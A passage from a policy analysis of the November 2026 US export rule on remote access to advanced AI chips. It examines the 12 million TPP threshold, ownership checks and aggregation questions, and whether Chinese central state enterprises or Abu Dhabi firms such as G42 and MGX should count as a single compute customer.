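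BIS may also face a challenge to its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought regulating remote access required a change in the law. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide from a Chinese law firm, reports that the bill had passed only the House of Representatives as of early December 2026.

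### The threshold in chips

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. It is the number of operations the chip can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group.

BIS did not convert the limit into chips, but an article in the National Law Review (2026) did so approximately:

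| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks of recent hardware are enough to exceed the limit, and it takes fewer chips to reach it with each generation because each chip is faster.

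The limit applies to the capacity a customer can use and seems to ignore how long they use it. A customer that rents 758 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, while one that rents 700 for two years does not, although the second could do about 96 times as much work. Egan and Heim's proposed threshold counts operations over time, so it would rank the second customer higher. Providers can check capacity more easily than total operations, because they can look at their current contracts without reconstructing a customer's history.

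Only advanced chips count towards the limit. If the national salt corporation runs its payroll on ordinary processors, it adds nothing to any total. This excludes much of the harmless office use that would inflate a combined total for state-owned firms. Some harmless use still counts, because a firm may rent a few advanced chips for customer service or weather forecasting.

The rule also exempts systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those used by online shops, if the supplier files certain information with BIS. There does not seem to be a similar exemption for other commercial uses.

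An earlier US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, allowed each customer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, according to the National Law Review, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally rescinded it with the November 2026 rule. The new limit is less than half the old one and applies to access through a data center, not to annual purchases.

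### Linked data centers and ownership checks

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two connected sites. The rule adds up access across "linked data centers", which are sites with a physical or digital connection that lets them work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Common ownership or a business partnership alone does not link them. AnJie Broad advises operators to check the network's layout and whether they can schedule work across the sites.

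BIS groups data centers by whether they can work together. For customers, it uses headquarters and ownership, which are easier to look up but are much weaker evidence of whether customers use compute jointly. A rule for state-owned firms could apply the data center test instead, based on whether two firms' clusters share workloads or data. The operator can observe some of this sharing on its own network, but it can hardly observe who sets a state-owned firm's budget.

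The ownership checks are in a note to section 744.24. A seller of chips has to obtain information about how the data center screens its customers. The screening must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by persons located or headquartered in China or another listed country. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller must resolve the doubt before selling.

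As in anti-dumping law, missing evidence counts against a company. But an exporter in an anti-dumping case has to prove its own independence and holds most of the relevant documents. Under the export rules, the seller relies on the data center for information, and the data center relies on its customers, so the seller can lose a sale because one of those customers will not disclose its shareholders.

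BIS said the ownership checks were meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a Chinese company could sell its AI division to its founders, who live in Shanghai, and the division could move its headquarters to Singapore. The new company would then have no headquarters or parent company in China. It would pass a check limited to headquarters and parent companies, but fail a check on ownership or control by persons located in China.

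It is less clear whether such a company falls under the licence requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement as covering firms that persons in China own or control. AnJie Broad keeps to the headquarters test and warns that having Chinese founders or minority shareholders is not a substitute for it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS appears to read "ultimate parent" broadly, to include control as well as ownership.

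China's 101 central enterprises are easy to identify as Chinese, because they have their headquarters in China and nobody disputes who owns them. The checks are meant to establish whether a customer is Chinese, so a data center can complete them in full without learning whether two of its state-owned customers are working on the same model.

### One total for all customers or one for each company

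Suppose a data center rents 60% of the limit to one Chinese company and 60% to another. Chips going there need a licence if the limit applies to all restricted customers together, because the total is 120%, but not if it applies to each company separately.

Two law firms have considered whether the limit applies to each restricted customer's access separately or to the combined access of all restricted customers at a data center. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that the rule does not clearly resolve this, and AnJie Broad thinks the question needs further analysis.

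Other firms summarised the rule as if the answer were obvious, but their wording differs. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to access for "a" company and advises operators to track compute for each customer group. A summary in the National Law Review also uses the singular. A&O Shearman and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) write "companies". Lawyers had to paraphrase a long rule within days, so their choice of singular or plural is weak evidence of what BIS meant. The summaries even differ on the number of embargoed countries, which Katten puts at 24 and AnJie Broad at 22.

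The provision's structure favours a combined total. The limit describes a data center, and in ordinary language a data center that rents 60% to each of two Chinese companies is providing 120% to Chinese companies. The word "aggregate" does not help, because the rule defines it as adding up chips.

The ownership checks also suggest that the limit applies to the combined total for all restricted customers. If it applied to each company separately, a company could avoid it by renting through subsidiaries, so BIS would have needed to explain when affiliates count as one customer. As the law firms describe them, the checks deal only with whether a customer has ties to a listed country, which is all an operator needs to know if it adds up every restricted customer.

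On the other side, a supplier that relies on the exemption for recommendation systems must tell BIS which company it supplies and the total TPP it provides to that company. BIS evidently expects operators to be able to measure each company's access. But it might want that detail under either reading, for instance to check that the exemption applies.

The practical consequences also favour a limit for each company. A large cloud provider with connected sites in many countries could have hundreds of Chinese customers, who together would quickly pass 758 H100s. A combined limit would then be close to a licence requirement for any business with China. BIS may have wanted that, but then it is hard to see why it set such a high limit instead of requiring a licence from the first chip.

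A combined total seems the somewhat better reading, but BIS would have to confirm it. Operators that cannot wait will probably use the combined total, because if it is below the limit, they need no licence under section 744.24 on any reading. The European Commission uses the same worst-case method. Operators who make a mistake also risk civil fines of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to AnJie Broad.

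### What each reading means for state-owned firms

The table applies the possible counts to customers of a single data center, which exceeds the limit at 758 H100s.

| Customers and the H100s they rent | All restricted companies together | Each central enterprise separately | Central enterprises as one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 central enterprises, 8 each | 808, licence | 8 each, no licence | 808, licence |
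| Four central enterprises, 340 each | 1,360, licence | 340 each, no licence | 1,360, licence |
| One central enterprise and one private Chinese company, 400 each | 800, licence | 400 each, no licence | 400 each, no licence |
| Two subsidiaries of one central enterprise, 400 each | 800, licence | 800, licence | 800, licence |

A combined total counts all restricted customers together, so it does not matter whether state-owned firms are one customer. A single eight-chip server for each of the 101 central enterprises is enough to exceed the limit. A Chinese grid operator, a private games company from Shenzhen and a Venezuelan oil firm could also exceed it together, though nobody would claim that those three act together. A combined total therefore does not support the idea that one government's firms form a single customer. It shows only that BIS wants to control how much compute these countries'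 companies rent in total from one place.

The combined total also misses some joint projects, because each data center or linked network has its own limit. If four central enterprises rent 340 H100s each from four unconnected providers, every provider is at 45% of the limit and none needs a licence on any of the three counts. This arrangement would be slow for training one large model but could work for tasks that divide easily into parts.

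If the limit applies to each company, the operator has to decide which affiliates count as one company. The headquarters test alone doesn't require this, because State Grid and SASAC are both in Beijing and an operator can classify a State Grid subsidiary as Chinese without deciding which of them is its ultimate parent. Once the operator has to add up affiliates, it counts one group if the ultimate parent is State Grid and all 101 groups if it is SASAC.

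The phrase "ultimate parent company" suggests tracing ownership no further than each central enterprise, because SASAC is a government commission, not a company. However, Holland & Knight observes that control may count as well as ownership. That suggests treating SASAC as the parent, since it appoints and removes the heads of these enterprises. The European Commission's ruling on CGN shows that a regulator can treat such powers as decisive. An operator would have little basis for predicting which view BIS would take.

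If each central enterprise counted as a separate customer, the Chinese government could create new allowances by splitting one group into two, each with its own 12 million TPP at every data center. A new group would not in itself be suspicious, because China founded two central enterprises in 2026 for reasons unrelated to this rule. If all central enterprises were counted together, a split would not increase their total allowance.

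Even if the limit applies to each company separately, the rule partly addresses joint projects because it covers compute that a data center provides "to or for" a restricted company. In the preamble, BIS applies this to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in the training, or supplies the model to it. The phrase could presumably also cover one Chinese firm renting chips for another. If four central enterprises each rented 340 H100s to train a model for one of them, the operator might have to count all 1,360 as compute for that one firm.

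This approach would connect the four firms because of what they were doing, regardless of who owns them, and would leave out the airline and the salt corporation. The difficulty is finding out what customers are doing. AnJie Broad lists what an operator's sales staff would need to know, including who asked for the training, who decides what the jobs contain, who receives the finished model, and whether the customer resells its capacity. A firm hiding a joint project could give false answers, but the questions are specific and the operator can compare answers from several customers.

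### The data center's main user

An older provision, section 744.23, applies more directly to the problem of state-owned firms. Since 2023, it has required a licence for advanced chips exported "for" an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. In the November 2026 rule, BIS explained that this includes chips for a data center where such an entity is the only remote user or uses more than 50% of the total compute. BIS says the provision always had this meaning, and encourages companies that read it more narrowly to report their own violations.

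This test is based on one customer's share of a data center's compute, so a facility well below 12 million TPP could fail it. Suppose a data center had 500 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 million. If one central enterprise used 60% of the compute, it was the main user and the chips needed a licence. If two central enterprises used 30% each, neither was the main user unless they counted as one entity.

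BIS's explanation refers to "an entity of concern" in the singular, and only one user can hold more than half, so there is less reason here to add up all Chinese customers. It therefore matters whether customers owned by the same state count as one entity. An operator deciding whether to report itself for past conduct also has to work out whether two state-owned customers in 2024 were really one.

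For a dedicated data center, counting customers by how they use the compute would often give a clear answer. If an operator built the facility for a joint project of the two firms, they share one cluster for one purpose, and treating each as a minor user would be artificial. If the firms rent separate servers for unrelated work, the operator learns little about who is using the facility from the fact that they share an owner.

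### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive certain US goods without a licence. A listed company could avoid this restriction by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS addressed this with *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the Affiliates Rule. The rule automatically extends the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed entities.

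BIS suspended the rule soon afterwards, initially from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027.

The rule passes a restriction down from an owner to the companies it owns. If a central enterprise is on the list and owns 60% of a software company, the software company is restricted too. A sister enterprise under SASAC is not, because the listed enterprise owns none of its shares. If BIS deliberately put SASAC itself on the list and treated it as the owner of the central enterprises, the restriction could reach all of them at once.

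The Affiliates Rule adds up the stakes that listed owners hold in the same company. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains that such a company must follow the strictest restrictions that apply to any of its owners. If two listed state-owned firms hold 30% and 25% of a joint venture, their combined 55% makes the joint venture restricted. If only the first is listed, its 30% is not enough. BIS does not treat the two owners as one entity or add up their purchases in either case.

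An exporter can apply the 50% threshold using shareholder records, without judging who controls a company, but the Entity List restrictions apply even if the exporter did not know about the ownership. A compute rule could use the same threshold to decide which subsidiaries belong to a central enterprise. The threshold could not determine whether two central enterprises belong together, because it would group all the firms under SASAC or, if SASAC did not count as an owner, treat them all as separate.

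### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers' identity

The November 2026 rule does not cover data centers in the United States. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed customer checks for American cloud companies that would have applied there, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposal's section on large AI training runs was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, while its section on customer identification was based on an earlier order from 2021.

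The proposal used much the same beneficial-owner test as American banking rules. The test can expose a shell company when several accounts have the same beneficial owner. A central enterprise has no large individual shareholders, so the provider would have to rely on the part of the test that covers substantial control.

The result would then depend on how far up the chain of control the provider looked, even if the firms' use of compute stayed the same. If the provider recorded only each firm's own executives, the firms would look unrelated. But if the power to appoint those executives also counted as control, the head of SASAC might belong in every firm's file, which would link all 101 firms.

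A provider could still use the names it collected. If the same executive managed the cloud accounts of two central enterprises, or the same engineers had access to both, the provider would have reason to ask whether the firms shared a project. It would need more than a list of owners, because the people who run a training job rarely own or chair the company.

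## Computing power held and rented by China's central state firms

The US limit of 12 million TPP applies to the compute that a data center provides to Chinese companies, but the figures that China's central enterprises publish mostly measure the computing power they have built or can offer to their own customers. These figures are very large, so a regulator who mistook them for what the firms rent from outside providers would badly misjudge how close the firms are to any threshold.

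### What the telecom operators report

The most detailed figures come from the three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which run large clouds as well as phone networks. They report their capacity for AI work in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10^18 floating-point operations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS.

| Operator | AI capacity, mid-2026 | Precision given with the figure | What it covers |
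|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 112.7 EFLOPS | 16-bit (FP16) | Self-built and rented |
| China Telecom | 70.8 EFLOPS | None | Its own capacity |
| China Telecom, wider figure | Over 118.8 EFLOPS | None | Its own capacity and other owners' capacity that its platform can reach |
| China Unicom | Over 45 EFLOPS | None | No breakdown |

China Mobile's figure comes from its *2026 Interim Results* (2026) and includes rented capacity, according to a footnote there. Yicai Global's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* also describes the company's 92.5 EFLOPS in 2025 as self-built and leased. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that the company added 24.8 EFLOPS of its own in six months. This is consistent with the 46 EFLOPS for 2025 in Caixin Global's *China Telecom to boost AI spending amid capex cut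 and slowing growth* (2026).

China Unicom's computing capacity hardly seems to have grown in the first half of 2026, even though its investment in computing rose by more than 80%. Its *Annual Report 2025* gave 45 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, and its *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) gives over 45. New data centers may take a while to fill with working chips, or the company may have repeated a round number.

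The three operators' own figures add up to about 228.5 EFLOPS. China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of June 2026, measured at 16-bit precision (周 and 唐, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*). If all three operators use the same precision, they have about a tenth of it. By the end of September, the national figure had risen by 407 EFLOPS to 2,592 EFLOPS (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). That three-month increase is far more than the three operators' combined capacity, so any total a regulator compiled would soon be out of date.

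SASAC's closest figure to a total is a growth rate. Its chairman said in March 2026 that the AI computing power built by central enterprises had grown 17 times in two years, China Daily reported. Calculating a total would require a starting figure, and the growth rate excludes computing power the firms rent.

Outside telecoms, spending plans are a poor guide to computing power. *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026) reports that State Grid plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, partly in digital and AI infrastructure. That budget also covers power lines, so it gives little idea of how many chips the company will own.

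### Why the figures do not add up neatly

A figure in EFLOPS means little without the precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Chips process shorter numbers faster. Nvidia's H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Its specialised AI circuits perform about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. An owner of 10,000 H100s could therefore truthfully report 0.67, 9.9 or 19.8 EFLOPS.

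This makes the operators' total of 228.5 EFLOPS uncertain. If China Telecom and China Unicom reported 8-bit speeds, their 16-bit capacity would be about half what they reported, and the total for the three operators would be about 171 EFLOPS. They seem more likely to use the ministry's 16-bit measure, as China Mobile does, but the figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

China's national computing statistics depend heavily on the method used. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cited a ministry figure of 90 EFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of 2024. The ministry also said its June 2026 figure was 177% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025. China cannot plausibly have increased its capacity nearly ninefold in six months, so the ministry probably changed the numerical precision or another part of its method.

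A 2023 government plan, translated by Georgetown University's research center CSET, aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. But Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025.

Similar confusion arose in April 2026, when the ministry announced 1,882 EFLOPS. The South China Morning Post calculated that this was more than 6,000 times the capacity of the Chinese machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, and some experts suspected hidden computing power. According to 陳, in *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*, computer scientist Jack Dongarra pointed out that China no longer submits details of its best machines to the list, and that figures for AI computing usually run higher than general-purpose measures. The TOP500 ranks machines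 by their speed with 64-bit numbers, so much of the gap comes from comparing two different kinds of arithmetic.

TPP partly solves the problem because it adjusts for bit length, and US rules use the highest result a chip achieves at any precision. An H100's 16-bit and 8-bit speeds both give about 15,800, but its 32-bit speed gives only about 2,100. Someone who multiplied a fleet's 32-bit total by 32 could therefore get about a seventh of its real TPP. An accurate conversion requires a list of the chips.

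China Mobile's figure includes the numerical precision, which allows a rough estimate. At 16 bits, 112.7 EFLOPS would be about 1.8 billion TPP, equal to about 114,000 H100s and 150 times the US limit. The true figure could be half that, because chip makers often advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in the data. This assumption doubles the number, and US rules ignore the doubling. Some of China Mobile's chips may also be too weak to count as advanced.

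The US limit applies to one data center or a group of linked ones, while China Mobile's capacity is spread across the country. The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) lists several clusters with more than 10,000 graphics processors each, 12 regional centers and 1,500 small sites near users. Comparing the company's national total with the limit gives a sense of scale, but a regulator applying the US rule would not make that comparison.

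### Owning, selling and renting

Customers use much of the operators' capacity. China Mobile earned 5.3 billion yuan from AI computing services in the first half of 2026, 130% more than a year earlier. China Telecom's revenue from such services nearly doubled, and China Unicom's cloud serves almost 400,000 companies. If a private games company trains a model on China Mobile's chips, the games company uses the compute, even though a state firm owns the hardware. The revenue figures do not show how much capacity the operators keep for their own models.

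The compute an operator sells is part of what it owns or rents, so adding sales to holdings would count the same chips twice. Combining several firms' totals can also count chips twice. Going by China Telecom's two figures, its scheduling platform, Xirang, can reach about 48 EFLOPS that belong to others. TelecomLead's earlier article, *China Telecom reveals AI deployment strategy during first-half*, reported 22 EFLOPS from 39 partners. If any of those partners is another central enterprise, its chips appear in both firms' totals. The same happens if China Mobile rents from another central enterprise.

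A foreign cloud provider that checks its customers normally sees only what they rent from it. Suppose a provider in Singapore rents 300 H100s to a subsidiary of China Telecom and 20 to a Chinese shipping line. Together they use 320, or 42% of the 758 needed to exceed the US limit, and China Telecom's 70.8 EFLOPS in China are not counted. If a threshold did count what firms own, grouping the telecom operators would not change their status, because each would be far over the threshold alone. China Unicom's 45 EFLOPS would be about 60 times the US limit if measured at 16 bits. Grouping would, however, put the salt corporation over the threshold because of other state firms' chips, which it had never used.

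The operators' half-year statements do not show how much computing capacity they rent abroad. China Mobile does not divide its total between self-built and rented capacity, or say where the rented part is. China Telecom's and China Unicom's chairmen give no figure for capacity rented from foreign providers. China Mobile reports 18.2 billion yuan of international revenue and China Unicom 7.7 billion, but this revenue comes from sales to others and covers far more than computing.

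Zhong reports that SASAC wants central enterprises to build and use domestically developed AI clusters faster, which should reduce their need to rent foreign ones. But China Mobile reports using more than 90% of its in-service capacity, and China Telecom reports 94%. This gives both companies a reason to rent more, though they could do so inside China.

An operator that did rent compute abroad might resell it. China Mobile says the number of Chinese companies it serves as they expand overseas grew by 19.6% in six months. If it rented foreign chips for these customers, the provider would see one large state-owned customer instead of many smaller users, some of them private. The provider would be over-aggregating even if it counted every state firm separately, and it could correct this only by asking who was running the jobs.

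### What SASAC asks of the firms

The strongest evidence of central direction is SASAC's "AI+" programme, which covers all central enterprises. SASAC has held special meetings on it two years in a row, and says the firms have developed more than 1,000 uses of AI in fields such as energy, manufacturing and telecoms. In August 2025 it named 40 uses as strategic and high-value, according to Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025).

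At a meeting in February 2026, SASAC's chairman told central enterprises to act as key providers of AI computing infrastructure and as "organizers of systematic industrial layouts" (Ren, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*, 2026). SASAC also wanted them to invest more in computing power and coordinate its development with electricity supply. By September it had a five-year plan that identified the main areas for the firms' investment. It had also mobilised them to plan projects for "six networks", including computing power, with about 2 trillion yuan of investment planned across the six for 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs set priorities in push to sharpen core competitiveness* (2026).

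The operators' spending fits these instructions. China Unicom reports that it "implemented the 'Six Networks' deployment" and raised computing to 37% of its capital expenditure. China Telecom planned to cut its total capital spending in 2026 while putting much more into AI computing. But the operators also had a commercial reason to shift spending to computing, because their older business was doing badly. China Mobile's revenue from communications services fell by 5.7% in the first half of 2026, partly because of a tax change, and Caixin Global described China Telecom's growth as stagnating. A private phone company in the same position might well have made the same choice.

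SASAC also grades the results. China Telecom reports that SASAC gave an A to a cloud computing consortium it leads and chose two of its datasets as exemplary. But this recognition is for one firm's achievements, so it can encourage firms to outdo each other as well as to cooperate.

Parts of the programme do call for joint work. etnet's *國資委：央企應積極擴大算力有效投資，建設「AI+」產業*, which relays a Xinhua report, describes steady progress in building and sharing datasets and mentions an open-source community called Huanxin that SASAC wants to upgrade. However, two firms can train on the same dataset without sharing chips. If they train separate models, each on its own compute, adding the two amounts would overstate what either can do.

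Some joint bodies also include members other than state firms. In February 2026, under SASAC's guidance, central enterprises formed a consortium for AI in robots and other machines. Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026) lists private companies, universities and research institutes among the members. If membership made firms a single compute customer, that customer would include the private members and exclude most central enterprises.

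China National Data Group, one of the newest central enterprises, was founded in October 2026 and develops data resources and data infrastructure. At its opening, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called on related enterprises to strengthen cooperation, according to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* (2026). The group could become a real link between central enterprises if it rented compute and trained models on data from several of them. Its mandate suggests this possibility, but the founding speeches are not evidence that it has happened.

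### How far the national computing network goes

China is building a national network meant to let users in one region run jobs on chips in another. If central enterprises already got their compute from such a network, the case for counting them as a single customer would be much stronger, because the state could move capacity between them without any change of ownership.

The network monitors far more computing power than it can schedule. According to Global Times, the national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities but can schedule only 110 EFLOPS. That is about 7% of the country's AI capacity at the end of 2025. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide (China Daily, *Nation's smart computing scale surges*, 2026), but monitoring how busy a data center is does not give the ministry power to assign its chips.

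The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), in *智能算力服务研究报告*, also names technical obstacles among the problems holding the industry back, including mixed hardware in different regions and network bottlenecks. China Unicom claims to have overcome some of these problems, with large-scale training and inference across regions on different kinds of chips. If so, splitting a project between sites is less of a handicap than Egan and Heim assumed. But the company is describing its own network, and training across two firms' networks would also require the firms to agree.

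Government policy affects where computing takes place. A policy document described by Global Times calls for moving suitable AI training and other work to western China, where the state wants more of the country's data centers. But two firms could both move work to the same western province without working together.

The network also mostly concerns the supply of compute. It helps customers find available chips, whoever owns them, so two operators that list their chips on the same platform are coordinating as sellers. A compute threshold is about buyers, and the platform connects buyers only if they share a job.

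### Three clouds and three sets of models

The operators have each built their own version of almost everything.

| | China Mobile | China Telecom | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | China Mobile Cloud | China Telecom Cloud | Unicom Cloud |
| Own AI models | Jiutian | Xingchen | 75 industrial models |
| Platform for scheduling compute | Computing Network Brain | Xirang | Xingluo |
| Service for using many AI models | MoMA | Xingchen TokenHub | UniAI MaaS |

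An owner seeking to maximise the three firms' joint profit would probably not pay for three of each. The European Commission drew a similar inference from EDF's plans for Belgian power plants. The clouds also compete for rank. China Mobile reports that it entered China's top three by public cloud revenue for the first time, which must have pushed another company down, though not necessarily a state-owned one.

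SASAC told all central enterprises to develop AI, so the fact that the three operators each built their own model is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. If each did so because its owner wanted every firm to have a model, the three models are a sign of common direction. They are still evidence against joint use, because three teams training three models need three separate lots of compute.

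Coordination is much clearer inside each company. China Mobile set up an Office of Computing Power in 2026 and reports moving towards "unified planning" and "centralized scheduling" of its computing resources. China Unicom reorganised itself under the slogan "One China Unicom". In all three companies, one platform allocates compute across the company's network. This is good evidence for counting each central enterprise and its subsidiaries as one customer. The three half-year statements describe no comparable coordination between the operators.

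China Telecom and China Unicom share more than 1.54 million 5G base stations and over 2 million 4G base stations, according to China Telecom's general manager, quoted in GMT8 Press (2026). This shows that two central enterprises can pool very expensive equipment for years, but not that the state runs them as one business, since phone companies with different private owners also share masts in many countries while competing for subscribers. China Telecom also reports extending "open sharing" to computing infrastructure, but does not name the firms that take part.

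The two companies may also have worked on the same AI computing system. China Telecom took part in a project on Pengcheng Cloud Brain, a very large domestic system, and the project won a first prize in China's national science and technology awards. China Unicom also reports a first prize for work on very large domestic AI computing but does not name the project. If it was the same project, it would be the most direct sign of cooperation on AI computing between two operators. Even then, it would show that they helped build a system, not that they used it together to train a model.

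Joint procurement would be useful evidence that the firms act as a single customer, because firms that buy chips or cloud contracts together have at least discussed what they need. The three chairmen mention no joint purchase of AI chips in their half-year statements, but this is only slight evidence that the firms buy separately, since companies have little reason to tell shareholders how they buy. Even a joint purchase could be a bulk order made to get a discount on servers that each firm then uses alone.

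### The EU criteria applied to an operator and a shipping line

The European Commission's two criteria in the CGN case were the firm's independence from the state and the state's ability to coordinate its firms.

If the Commission reasoned as it did about CGN, it would almost certainly find that the operators are not independent. SASAC has the same powers over their parent groups, and the evidence that it influences their strategy is stronger than it was for CGN. The rules in that case only required firms to report their investment plans, whereas in 2026 SASAC had its own five-year plan for where central enterprises should invest and had mobilised them for particular kinds of project.

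China Unicom could still offer some evidence that it is a separate customer. Public shareholders own 20.1% of the company listed in Hong Kong, and they would lose money if that company held back to help a rival. Its directors also regard Unicom Group, not SASAC, as its ultimate holding company. Their statement carries less weight because it identifies the company at the top of the group for accounting purposes and does not establish who directs that company.

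The operators would probably fail the coordination criterion as well. They are in the same industry, the state is connecting their computing facilities to a national network, and two of them already share base stations. The criterion requires only that the state could coordinate them, and it plainly could. If the Commission instead gave weight to how the firms behave, as it did with EDF, the operators would have a serious case for separate treatment because they offer rival clouds and models. China Mobile's case would be the strongest, since it is not part of the base-station agreement.

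On independence, China Telecom and a state shipping line are in the same position as two state telecom operators, because SASAC's powers, the "AI+" programme and the five-year plan cover all of them. The pairs differ on coordination, because the evidence about base stations, scheduling platforms and competing clouds all comes from telecoms, and none of it links a telecom company to a ship operator. If the European Commission grouped firms by industry, as it did in the CGN case, it would put the three telecom operators together and leave the shipping line out.

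That boundary could easily move, because the "six networks" include logistics and new power grids as well as computing and communications. A shipping line and a telecom operator could both be investing under the same SASAC programme. If taking part in a common programme were enough to show coordination, the shipping line and the power companies would be grouped with the operators. The Commission relied on a category almost as broad when it extended its reasoning from nuclear reactors to oil refineries.

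Even for the operators, the EU criteria would show only that the state could coordinate three sellers of computing power in China. A provider in Singapore with accounts from China Mobile and China Telecom would still have to find out whether the two companies were using its chips for the same work. It would have much less reason to expect shared work between China Telecom and the shipping line.

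## State-owned AI companies in the Gulf

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, a handful of state-linked companies buy AI chips in very large numbers for their main business, and some of the same people lead several of them. This makes them much better candidates for counting as one compute customer than China's central enterprises, most of which are in other businesses and use AI as a tool. It is less clear that the Gulf companies are all state-owned, because the UAE's main AI company, G42, may belong largely to a member of the ruling family.

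### Mubadala, MGX and G42

The relevant UAE companies are all in the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Mubadala is a state investment fund, and MGX is a newer fund that invests in AI. G42 is an AI group that includes the cloud division Core42 and the data-center operator Khazna.

| Company | Known or reported owners | Undisclosed or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, Mubadala, Microsoft, Silver Lake | Size of Mubadala's stake; whether control is private or public |
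| Khazna | G42 (majority), MGX and Silver Lake (minorities) | Size of each stake |
| MGX | Mubadala and G42 | Exact shares |

Khazna belonged to Mubadala until it passed to G42, together with the IT company Injazat, when Mubadala took its stake in G42, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. In March 2025 Khazna (2025) announced that MGX and the American private equity firm Silver Lake had become minority shareholders. The telecom group e&, whose main shareholder is the UAE's federal government, gave up its stake at about the same time. MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* reports that e& agreed to sell its 40% for $2.2 billion in a deal with G42, a price that values Khazna at about $5.5 billion. Companies under the same direction have less need to pay each other full prices, so the sale is some evidence that e& acts separately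 from G42.

MGX's ownership is harder to establish. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, an online dossier, cites a July 2025 filing with the US securities regulator in which one chain of ownership leads to Mubadala and another to G42. The dossier lists "50–75 percent" beside a company in each chain. If both figures are stakes in MGX's holding company, each side must own exactly half, because two larger stakes would exceed 100%. But the dossier is a secondary source, and it adds that the filer asked the regulator to keep some ownership details confidential.

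The links in leadership are clearer. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42 and, according to the dossier, MGX. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala and chairs the government agency that advises the president on strategy. Mubadala Capital's *A partner of choice* lists him as vice-chairman of MGX and a director of G42. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* names a third official on G42's board, Jassem Al Zaabi, whom Silver Lake identified as chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department. The other four directors are G42's chief executive, its general counsel, Microsoft's president and a co-head of Silver Lake.

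In Abu Dhabi, two men who help direct G42's strategy also help direct the fund that invests alongside it, so they can coordinate the two without an order from above. China's SASAC can appoint the heads of both State Grid and the salt corporation, but those are different people running different businesses.

Accounts of G42's status differ. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) calls it "state-run", while Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes it as controlled by Tahnoon. Ithildin traces his holding through a company, Royal Group. These descriptions may all be accurate, since a senior official can own a company privately and still run it in line with government policy. But a counting rule that starts with majority state-owned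 firms might miss G42.

The banking test for beneficial owners would work better here than for China's central enterprises, where it identified no common individual. The test should identify Tahnoon as a beneficial owner of G42, and possibly of MGX if chairing the fund counts as substantial control. A provider that compared the two companies' files would then have a reason to ask about shared projects. It would also find his name in other files, because Royal Group reportedly also owns 61% of IHC, a listed holding company that he chairs.

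### The Public Investment Fund and Humain

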